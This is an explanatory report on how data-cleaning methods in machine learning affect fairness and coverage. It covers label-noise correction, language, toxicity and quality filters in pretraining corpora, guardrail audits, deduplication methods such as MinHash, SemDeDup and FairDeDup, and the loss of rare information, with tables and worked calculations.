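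The steep fall at higher corruption may come largely from the definition too. Wrongly labelled images are usually difficult to learn, so when 40% of the images are corrupted, the corrupted ones can fill nearly all of the most difficult 20% and leave little room for clean images. With 20% corruption and a wider cut-off of 30%, hard images again account for 65.2% of the false positives. The near-zero figure at 40% therefore does not show that heavily corrupted data are safe to clean automatically.

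Chen and colleagues also warn that a cleaner can appear more precise because it removes fewer images. A redesigned version seemed to produce far fewer false positives, but the advantage disappeared when they made both versions remove the same number of images. Comparisons of how often two cleaners delete records from rare groups need the same adjustment.

Flags are also less reliable in other kinds of data when errors are rare. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of materials data collected from published papers, 55% of flags were right when 5% of the records were wrong, compared with 85% when 15% were wrong. In an error-free version of the data, a model-based detector still flagged 4.5% of the records, and deleting them made predictions slightly worse.

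Deleting records with suspicious labels did not help in a test on operational data either. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used records of 870,514 apps to predict which ones would be removed from Google's app store. Three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 labels as suspicious, but neither deleting those records nor flipping their labels improved the model. So few changes could hardly affect the overall result, and the test data probably contained the same kind of errors, which would hide some of the benefit.

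Deletion can help a lot when many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues used a different detector, which compares how each training example would change the model. Removing the examples it flagged raised accuracy in all 22 tests with noisy labels, by an average of 11.6 points. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by no more than two points.

### Correcting labels that reflect discrimination

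Leaving wrong labels in place can also be unfair, particularly when one group has more of them. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. Measured against the recorded labels, the model looks fair because it finds 50% of the positive cases in each group, but measured against the true labels, it finds 50% in one group and 67% in the other. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) also reports that label errors distort measures of disparity, especially for minority groups, even when the training method is designed to handle them.

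In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) found that correcting more labels does not always make a model fairer. They simulated discrimination by changing labels in favour of one group, then tested six methods for correcting them. The method that restored the most original labels produced a model that was hardly fairer than one trained on the biased labels. A method based on clustering reduced discrimination the most, but the resulting model's predictions were less accurate. A third method, which changes a label only when two very different models agree, offered the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

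The overall share of correct labels can hide errors in a small group. Suppose a file has 1,000 records, and 40 of the 100 people in a minority group have wrong labels. A method that changes nothing gets 96% of the labels right, while one that corrects all 40 but wrongly changes 50 labels elsewhere gets 95%, even though it has removed the bias against the minority.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose the "protected" group arbitrarily in ordinary datasets and assumed that the original labels were correct, so their ranking of methods may not hold for real discrimination. A later method, *GFLC* (2025), corrects labels with the aim of demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive predictions across groups. In the paper's tests, it balanced fairness and performance better, especially when many labels were wrong. But equal rates are a questionable goal when groups really differ. Older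 people have more heart disease than younger people, for example, so equalising their rates could mean changing correct diagnoses.

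## Language, quality and toxicity filters in pretraining corpora

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, or of images with text, on which developers first train an AI model. Many corpora come mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that much of the web is boilerplate, computer code, pornography or hate speech. Developers therefore have good reasons to filter it, and they have to use software because nobody can read billions of pages.

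### From web page to training text

Suppose a sexual-health nurse in Hong Kong runs an English-language website for transgender patients. One page answers readers' questions, some of them in Chinese, and gives most of the advice in short lists. The page is accurate and useful, but any of five common data-cleaning stages could remove it. Developers differ in which stages they use and in what order.

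Language identification usually comes early. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer discards pages below a cut-off. According to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), developers have used cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.65 with one popular tool, while Google researchers used 0.99 with another to build the C4 corpus. These tools normally score whole pages, so the Chinese questions could cause the filter to discard the nurse's English answers. Some tools also misclassified English passages that contained the names of products, people or places outside English-speaking countries.

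Heuristic rules remove pages because of their form. The rules for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, set limits on length, repetition and symbols, and check for common words such as "the", "and" and "with". A list of symptoms contains few of those words. When Lucy and colleagues applied the Gopher rules, the rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion websites but only 19% from legal websites. Many of the fashion pages were little more than product names and specifications. A poem or a table of drug doses might fail for similar reasons.

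A word blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4's list, which came from the image company Shutterstock, covers mainly sexual vocabulary and includes "sex", so it would certainly remove the nurse's page. Other lists, such as Hatebase, target slurs. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested a version of Hatebase and found "slave", "blacks" and "married to" among its most frequent matches. All three could appear in an ordinary biography. Longer pages are more likely to be removed. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of containing a listed word, a page of 100 sentences has a 63% chance of being removed.

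A toxicity classifier uses the wording of a text as a whole to estimate the probability that it is toxic. Developers train the classifier on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless, then discard text that scores above a cut-off, such as 0.8. If "transgender" appears mostly in insults in the training comments, the classifier may learn to rate text as more likely to be toxic because it contains the word. It can also learn the labellers' prejudices about dialect. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

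A quality filter keeps pages that resemble text its designers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. Each word or short phrase has a weight, and the weights on a page add up to a total s. The classifier converts the total into a probability:

**P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))**

The score does not depend on whether the nurse's advice is correct. If the advice has a total of 1 in formal prose and −1 in a chatty, first-person style, the formal version scores 73% and the chatty one 27%.

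Some developers use perplexity instead, which measures how badly a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page:

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each word in turn. The developer discards pages with high perplexity, which can penalise African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own regular grammar. In AAL, "He at home" is a normal sentence. Suppose the model gives the words of "He is at home" probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, so the perplexity is 32. If "at" has a probability of only 0.0001 directly after "He", and "He" and "home" keep the same probabilities, the perplexity of "He at home" is 271.

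Small differences between groups in removal rates can add up over several filters, as they do when an analysis requires many complete fields. They add up less if the same pages fail several filters. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, and they acknowledge that developers combine them.

### Whose writing the filters remove

A filter can remove text written by members of a group or text about them. Removing an insult aimed at a transgender woman may do some good, but removing her recipe because of how she writes does not. Most audits measure only one of these two kinds of removal, so evidence that a filter removes mentions of women, for example, does not show that it removes women's writing.

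In an early study of writing by different groups, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For instance, a doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of only one percentage point. Together, the estimates imply that a school in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. The school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

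The topic made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the quality score far better than the examiners' marks did.

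AboutMe extended this work to 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, and for most of them measured the effect of discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages or keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. Topic again had a strong effect. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' websites when it discarded the bottom 10% overall. A filter trained on pages linked from Reddit retained 43% of game developers' pages when it kept only the top 10% overall.

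Geography mattered most for language identification. One tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Websites from Asia had lower English scores than those from any other continent, even after adjustment for topic and length. These figures probably understate the problem, because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that had already scored above 0.5 for English.

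Other results went against the idea that filters favour the powerful. Individuals' pages did better overall than organisations' pages under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. A country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did have lower quality scores, but the relationship was small.

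### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American Language (AAL) and found very little of it. About 65 documents per million were AAL in RedPajama, compared with about 9 per million in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

Such differences could come from a corpus's sources as well as its filters. C4 allows a more direct comparison because it is available with and without its blocklist.

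| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents that the classifier labelled AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The blocklist removed documents labelled AAL at nearly five times the overall rate. It also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "He running", were the most common AAL feature before filtering but much rarer afterwards.

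Many documents labelled AAL were not AAL. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read a sample from C4. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the 37% removed was spam. But the annotators found real AAL more often in texts the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept. If the same is true across C4, the list removed more than 37% of the real AAL.

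Not every text in AAL is by an AAL speaker. The annotators thought 51% of the texts with AAL features that passed the blocklist were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A dialect audit is therefore only a rough guide to whose writing a filter removes.

The blocklist removed many offensive texts, as intended, but annotators judged 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Some writers had avoided the list by replacing letters with asterisks or changing the spelling. The annotators often disagreed about which texts were inappropriate, and their agreement about which were stereotypical was no better than chance.

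Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters. They ran the filters on equal numbers of web documents in AAL and in White Mainstream English, their name for the variety associated with white Americans and common in schools and newspapers. They then compared how the filters treated AAL from recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics.

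| Texts compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Web documents in AAL and in White Mainstream English | 13 of 16 filters scored AAL lower |
| AAL conversations, tweets and lyrics | 11 of 16 filters scored conversations highest |
| AAL tweets and lyrics | 12 of 16 filters scored tweets higher |

Both the language filter and the toxicity filter scored African American Language (AAL) lower. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as their model of good text. Topic may explain this, since Lucy and colleagues found that a filter trained on Wikipedia favours pages about music, and many documents labelled AAL mention musicians.

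The result of 13 out of 16 supports the claim that filters disadvantage AAL, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The filters' average scores don't show how many documents would be removed, which depends on where a developer sets the cut-off. The test used only documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and most of the C4 texts in that range turned out not to contain AAL. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues both found that longer texts usually score higher.

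The comparison of sources avoids some of these problems because the recorded conversations are real speech by AAL speakers. But it included no equivalent conversations between white Americans, so it cannot show whether the filters would have scored those even higher. Deas and colleagues also point out that few transcripts of AAL conversations exist online. A filter that favours them will therefore not bring much AAL into a corpus.

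### Whose mentions the filters remove

According to Hong and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that C4's blocklist was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalized identities. Hong and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a filter for captioned images.

DataComp, a benchmark for building image datasets, uses OpenAI's CLIP model to filter out images whose captions match them poorly. CLIP converts each image and its caption into lists of numbers, and the filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose lists are most similar. Captions with terms such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms, even though CLIP was not designed to detect toxicity. Captions in English passed more often than those in any other common language, probably because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

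The results for faces were mixed. Hong and colleagues used commercial software to guess the sex and age of people in about 11,000 images with a single face. Women made up about 41% of the people shown before filtering and 38% afterwards. Images of older women passed the filter less often than those of older men, but images of girls passed more often than those of boys. Images that another method classed as Asian passed least often, and those it classed as Black passed most often. All these categories are software guesses, which are less accurate for some groups than others.

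Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven text filters on the same web pages. They identified people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. They divided people into Western and "post-colonial" groups by country of birth, but classed minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
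|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

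The blocklists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Some of the ratios between removal rates are large, but the differences are usually less than one percentage point. The filters did not consistently disadvantage post-colonial people. The Shutterstock list, for instance, removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people.

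The quality filters removed far more text and had the opposite effect. The filter trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By calculation from the table, the Shutterstock list would reduce that share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both could therefore produce a corpus with a higher share of mentions of women than the original web pages.

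The quality filter was more likely to keep harmful sentences than other sentences, so it did not necessarily make the corpus safer for women. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the harmful ones.

Part of the gender gap under the other filters comes from the subject matter. Among Western women, the occupation that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, although it was not one of the five most common in the unfiltered text. These filters could remove interviews with these women about their working conditions along with the pornography that many people would want removed, and a count of mentions cannot distinguish the two.

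Which sentences are removed also depends on the classifier. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so two developers who both say they removed toxic text may have removed mostly different sentences. The study covered only people with Wikidata entries, so it provides little evidence about private individuals or general mentions of a group.

### The June 2026 audit

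*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The tests covered words for groups, such as "transgender", as well as named people. For each group, the table shows the share of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender |
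|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase blocklist | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, but only one of the four filters did. Hatebase flagged mentions of Western Europeans about twice as often as mentions of people from other regions (15.1% against 7.5%). The paper's conclusion that all the filters flag marginalized groups too often is therefore too strong.

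The percentages also cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure the share of all transgender mentions that a filter would remove from the web. This restriction can create a gap between groups where none exists, or hide a real one. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B, and a blocklist flags 10 of each. Other filters flag 3 more sentences about group A and 10 more about group B. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 10 out of 13 (77%) for group A and 10 out of 20 (50%) for group B, even though it flagged 1% of all sentences about each group.

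The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned Central Americans. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The two high rates may reflect a few types of repeated page, such as advertisements for pornography, more than how people usually write about Central Americans, but the audit did not test this.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged described how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin, and an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information. Removing such text deprives readers of every group of safety-relevant knowledge.

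The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general. Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and people are probably more willing to keep those than sentences that every system flags. The researchers also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from whether the text is toxic. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect).

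The filters missed harmful text too. Among sentences that none of the four had flagged, MD-Judge classed 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people. Loosening the filters to keep more valid text about transgender people would probably let more harmful text through.

### What developers disclose

Nearly all this evidence concerns public filters or copies that researchers built from published descriptions. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention their methods, and the report on Google's Gemma gave only a generic description. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* states that none of the companies that report filtering data for safety describe their methods or how much they remove. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate deletion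 rates for dialects, identity groups or rare medical information in those models' training data.

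## Deduplicating training data

A corpus that has passed every quality filter can still contain many copies of the same content. Developers deduplicate it by removing or merging records that seem to repeat one another. While an agency merging administrative records wants one record per person, a developer wants one copy of each piece of content, and so has to decide how similar two pages or photographs must be to count as the same.

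### Why developers remove copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) reported that the C4 corpus contained one 61-word passage 61,036 times. Models tend to memorize text repeated this often. When Lee and colleagues trained a model once through the original C4, 1.9% of its output consisted of long passages copied from the training data, compared with less than 0.2% for models trained on deduplicated versions. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the benefit for passages repeated fewer than 35 times. Models memorized 1.2% of these passages after exact deduplication and 3.6% without it.

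Deduplication also saves computation. It made the datasets up to 19% smaller, and the resulting models generally predicted new text no worse. It also helps keep test questions out of the training data, where a model could memorize the answers. In C4, 4.6% of the validation examples had a near-copy in the training set. But methods that compare wording miss most paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), the best single method removed only 6.5% of the training documents that matched a test question in meaning.

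Lee and colleagues pointed out that attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages might leave a quotation without its author's name. They did not investigate this or other possible harms.

### Copies and near-copies

Exact deduplication finds identical documents or passages. Near-duplicate deduplication usually compares overlapping word sequences. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and calculates

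**similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either**

Two 200-word leaflets about a medicine, one for adults and one for infants, might differ only in the word for the patient and the dose. Each leaflet has 196 runs of five consecutive words, and the two changed words, in the middle of the text, alter ten of them. The leaflets therefore share 186 of 206 distinct runs, a similarity of 90%. Most near-duplicate filters would delete one of the leaflets, although a parent who followed the adult leaflet could harm an infant.

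To avoid comparing every pair of documents, developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It converts each run of words into a number with a scrambling function and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The software repeats this with many functions, arranges the results in r groups of b numbers, and flags two documents if all the numbers in at least one group agree. For documents with similarity s, the probability of a flag is

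**1 − (1 − s^b)^r**

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, then checked each flagged pair more closely. Two later projects used b = 8 and r = 14, which flags more pairs that are only moderately similar.

| Similarity | Flagged with b = 20, r = 450 | Flagged with b = 8, r = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% | 56% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 92% |

Many of the near-copies that Lee and colleagues found were automatically generated pages, such as advertisements for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik. Losing one of those does little harm. But another pair was two Wikipedia pages that had similar wording because both followed a template, though they covered different categories of a Pakistani television award.

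Deletion rates can differ greatly between languages. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) used the looser settings to build an Armenian news corpus from 5.8 million articles. The same deduplication procedure removed 22.4% of the Armenian articles but only 0.9% of a similar Russian collection. Arakelyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Armenian news market, not to their software. If Armenian outlets reprint each other more, the corpus lost many copies but not necessarily much information.

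The other project was FineWeb2, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for nine of those languages and found that deduplication generally helped. The size of the benefit varied, with no clear relationship to how much text a language has.

Removing every duplicate may not be best, however. *LLM360 K2* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models can train less efficiently after deduplication across a whole corpus, possibly because it removes more good documents than bad ones. People repost good articles, so the number of copies is some evidence of quality. Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated FineWeb2 and then repeated some documents up to ten times. The number of repeats depended on how often quality filters rejected documents that had the same number of copies before deduplication. In French, the filters rejected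 an above-average share of the documents without duplicates, so those documents appear only once.

This improved the models' scores, but it reduces the share of text that nobody reposts. If half of a corpus's distinct documents appear once and the other half ten times, the first half makes up 9% of the training text. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks do not measure bias or diversity. *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages* (2026) proposes repeating the whole corpus a controlled number of times for languages with very little text, in this case Mexican Nawatl.

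### Deduplication by meaning

Semantic deduplication looks for items with the same content even if their words or pixels differ. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a widely used method and tested it on LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned web images. It has four steps:

1. A pretrained model, here CLIP, converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
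2. The software sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters and compares images only within a cluster, which cuts the number of comparisons about 40,000-fold.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Pairs above a threshold count as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the centre of the cluster and deletes the others.

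The method ignores captions. It detected many redundant images, including about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Removing 37% of the images did not reduce average accuracy, and removing half lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by less than half a percentage point. Results varied more on individual tasks. With 37% removed, accuracy fell by 6.4 points on satellite scenes and rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits.

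NVIDIA includes the approach in its NeMo Curator software for preparing text. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version that removed about 30% of the training videos and kept the highest-resolution copy in each set of duplicates.

Abbas and colleagues set the threshold to reach a chosen dataset size, much as some outlier software flags a fixed share of records. Removing half of LAION-440M required a threshold of about 0.88. At loose thresholds, the software also deletes pictures of different things that carry similar information, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. Deleting such pictures of dogs may be fine, but it is riskier to delete pictures of people whom the embedding model does not distinguish well.

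Suppose a cluster contains nine street photographs, each of a different person in a wheelchair. The embedding model was trained on few images of wheelchair users, so its embeddings of these photographs capture little besides the wheelchair. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

| Photographs | Number | Angle between neighbours | Similarity of neighbours | Kept |
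|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 6 | 20° | 0.94 | 6 |
| Wheelchair users | 3 | 5° | 0.996 | 1 |

Deduplication reduces wheelchair users from a third of the photographs to a seventh. If the three wheelchair users were waiting at the kerb, crossing, and tipped over in the road, the dataset also loses two of those three situations.

Deduplication can instead raise the minority's share if websites repost pictures of the majority more often.

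### Removing half of LAION-400M

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how deduplication affects fairness. They trained one CLIP model on the roughly 375 million LAION-400M images still available, a second on the half that SemDeDup kept, and a third on the half kept by their own method, FairDeDup, which chooses differently among duplicates.

Standard accuracy barely changed. The model's top five guesses included the right ImageNet label 89.9% of the time with all the data and 89.7% with either half. Slyman and colleagues then used FACET, a dataset of photographs labelled with people's occupations and apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each of 52 occupations, they calculated the equal opportunity gap, based on how often the model recognised the occupation.

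| Average gap between | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine- and feminine-looking people | .104 | .113 | .109 |
| People with lighter and darker skin | .100 | .112 | .105 |
| Middle-aged and younger people | .063 | .059 | .075 |
| Middle-aged and older people | .098 | .096 | .087 |

SemDeDup widened the average gender and skin-tone gaps by about one percentage point each and slightly narrowed both age gaps. The largest gender gap in any occupation grew from .303 to .346, but the largest skin-tone gap shrank from .354 to .342.

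These changes are small, and deduplication may not have caused all of them. Slyman and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models trained on half the data also had half as many training steps, and the study had no model trained on a random half for comparison.

A separate test avoids these problems because it did not involve training. Slyman and colleagues deduplicated the FACET images directly, ten times with different clusters. Under SemDeDup, the share of images showing people in minority gender categories (feminine, non-binary or other) fell consistently but modestly, from 32.9% to 31.9% on average. If SemDeDup removed half of the images here too, it deleted about 51.5% of those in the minority categories and 49.2% of the rest.

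### How FairDeDup chooses

FairDeDup starts with 110 descriptions of people, such as "old black woman" and "young latino man". It uses CLIP to score how well each image fits each description. Within a cluster, it tracks each description's average score across the images kept so far. From each new group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best fits the description with the lowest average.

For example, suppose the software is deduplicating photographs of doctors, and those it has kept so far match "old woman" less well than any other description. If the next three near-duplicates score 0.17, 0.20 and 0.24 on that description, the software keeps the third because it matches best.

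FairDeDup produced smaller average gender and skin-tone gaps than SemDeDup, but both gaps were still slightly larger than with all the data. It did worse than SemDeDup on the gap between middle-aged and younger people. In a test of image searches, the most over-represented age group also dominated the results more than under SemDeDup. In the FACET images, FairDeDup raised the share of minority gender categories only from 31.9% to 32.3%.

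The rule is limited partly because it still keeps only one image from each group of duplicates, so it would delete two of the three wheelchair users in the earlier example, just as SemDeDup would. Slyman and colleagues also warn that it cannot balance male and female dancers if the software puts them in separate clusters, because the rule processes each cluster separately. The rule relies on CLIP to determine who fits a description, so it inherits CLIP's biases.

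### Evidence from language models

There seems to be no equivalent of the FairDeDup experiment for language models, and the closest evidence concerns specialised documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that a fixed similarity threshold deletes valuable technical pages because pages in one field share many terms. In their tests, 37.5% of the matches with a similarity of 0.99 or more were false positives.

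Their alternative adds up penalties over several matches and deletes a document only if the total exceeds 10. A match of 0.99 or more adds 8, so two such matches are enough to delete a document but one is not. This cut the false positives in the top range to 28.0%. Both figures cover documents of all kinds, so they do not show that specialised pages are affected more than others.

What counts as redundant is also debatable. Li, Zhou and colleagues include tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions, which differ only in their numbers. A model can learn the format from one page, but a resident of a small state needs that state's rate.

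Pressure to remove more of this material may grow. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how an English text and its translation into Chinese, French or German would each change a model during training. The two changes were more alike in more capable models, which suggests that translations act more like duplicates as models become more capable. They also found that repeated data harmed larger models more. But deleting the translations would be a mistake if the model is meant to serve speakers of those languages, because it still needs text to learn them from.

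### When links between faces form chains

Most deduplication software links similar items and treats everything in a connected chain as one item. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, November 2026) describes how this can go wrong in face recognition. Face recognition systems accept two photographs as the same person if their similarity is above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold to achieve a target rate of false matches, such as one in a million comparisons of different people, then report how often the system wrongly rejects two photographs of the same person.

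Cleaning the test set can greatly raise or lower the measured rejection rate. In MS1MV3, a collection of 93,431 identities, the same image sometimes appears under two names, which is scored as a perfect false match. Merging such duplicates cut the rejection rate from 72.1% to 3.6% at a target false match rate of one in ten million. Removing people who also seemed to be in the model's training data, together with deduplication, raised the rejection rate from 1.4% to 19.1% at a target of one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference.

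Dai and colleagues first describe a failure called percolation. If the threshold for duplicates is too low, A links to B and B to C, until the software treats a large number of different people as one. In a random network, this happens once each member has more than one link on average. Suppose a group has 10,000 identities and any two of them have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false link. Each then has about two links, and about 80% of the group ends up in a single chain. In a group of 80,000 with a 1 in 400,000 chance, the average is only 0.2 links and the chains stay short. Links in real data are not random, but a group whose faces a model confuses is at greater risk.

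Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.70, at which the largest chain in MS1MV3 joined only seven identities. They recommend always reporting the size of the largest chain. They did not compare demographic groups.

The second failure, censoring, makes a system look better than it is. If the software removes every pair with a similarity above 0.70, it also removes pairs of different people who look very much alike. No remaining pair of different people can then score above 0.70, even if the system would often confuse such people in use. The bias is greatest when the system's own threshold is close to 0.70. At a target of one in 100 million, the threshold was 0.67, so Dai and colleagues' software marks that result as censored.

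They nevertheless argue that a false removal usually does little harm. The model stays the same, so comparisons among the remaining people are still valid, and the test set has one person fewer. With 10,102 people there are about 51 million possible pairs, and removing one person eliminates 0.02% of them. They could therefore accept many false removals. A reviewer checked 100 people in another test set whom the software had flagged as overlapping with the training data. The reviewer could judge 58 of them, and an estimated 69% of the flags were correct.

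This argument is reasonable if the false removals are scattered. It is weaker if they fall on one small group or on people who look alike, who are hardest for the system to tell apart. It also applies only to test sets, because a false removal from training data changes what the model learns. Dai and colleagues report that the developers of WebFace42M, a training set with about two million identities, compared the average faces of different identities. When the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, too low to merge the identities with confidence, the developers deleted the one with fewer photographs.

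## What models lose on rare inputs when training data are filtered

How much harm a wrong removal does to a model depends largely on how many similar examples remain. Suppose a developer trains a model on a random million documents, and one document in 100,000 describes a particular emergency, such as a child swallowing a button battery. The developer can expect about ten documents on it. There could be more or fewer by chance, and the probability of having none at all is

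**P(none) = e^(−expected number)**

which is about 0.005%. The table shows how this changes when a filter removes some of the documents.

| Share removed | Documents expected | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 9% |

A common situation easily survives the same filter. If one document in 1,000 describes it, removing 90% still leaves about 100.

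A filter can also erase many rare situations without removing much text. Suppose 1,000 different situations each occur once in 100,000 documents. A corpus of a million documents probably covers all of them. If the filter removes a random 90% of the documents about these situations, about 370 situations disappear and another 370 appear only once. These removals total about 9,000 documents, less than 1% of the corpus.

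In a corpus of a billion documents, the same filter would leave about 1,000 documents on each situation, so the problem would affect only much rarer situations. But the calculation also assumes that each document is kept or removed independently, which isn't true of a blocklist. If every page about a disease uses a word on the list, the blocklist removes them all.

### Learning from a single example

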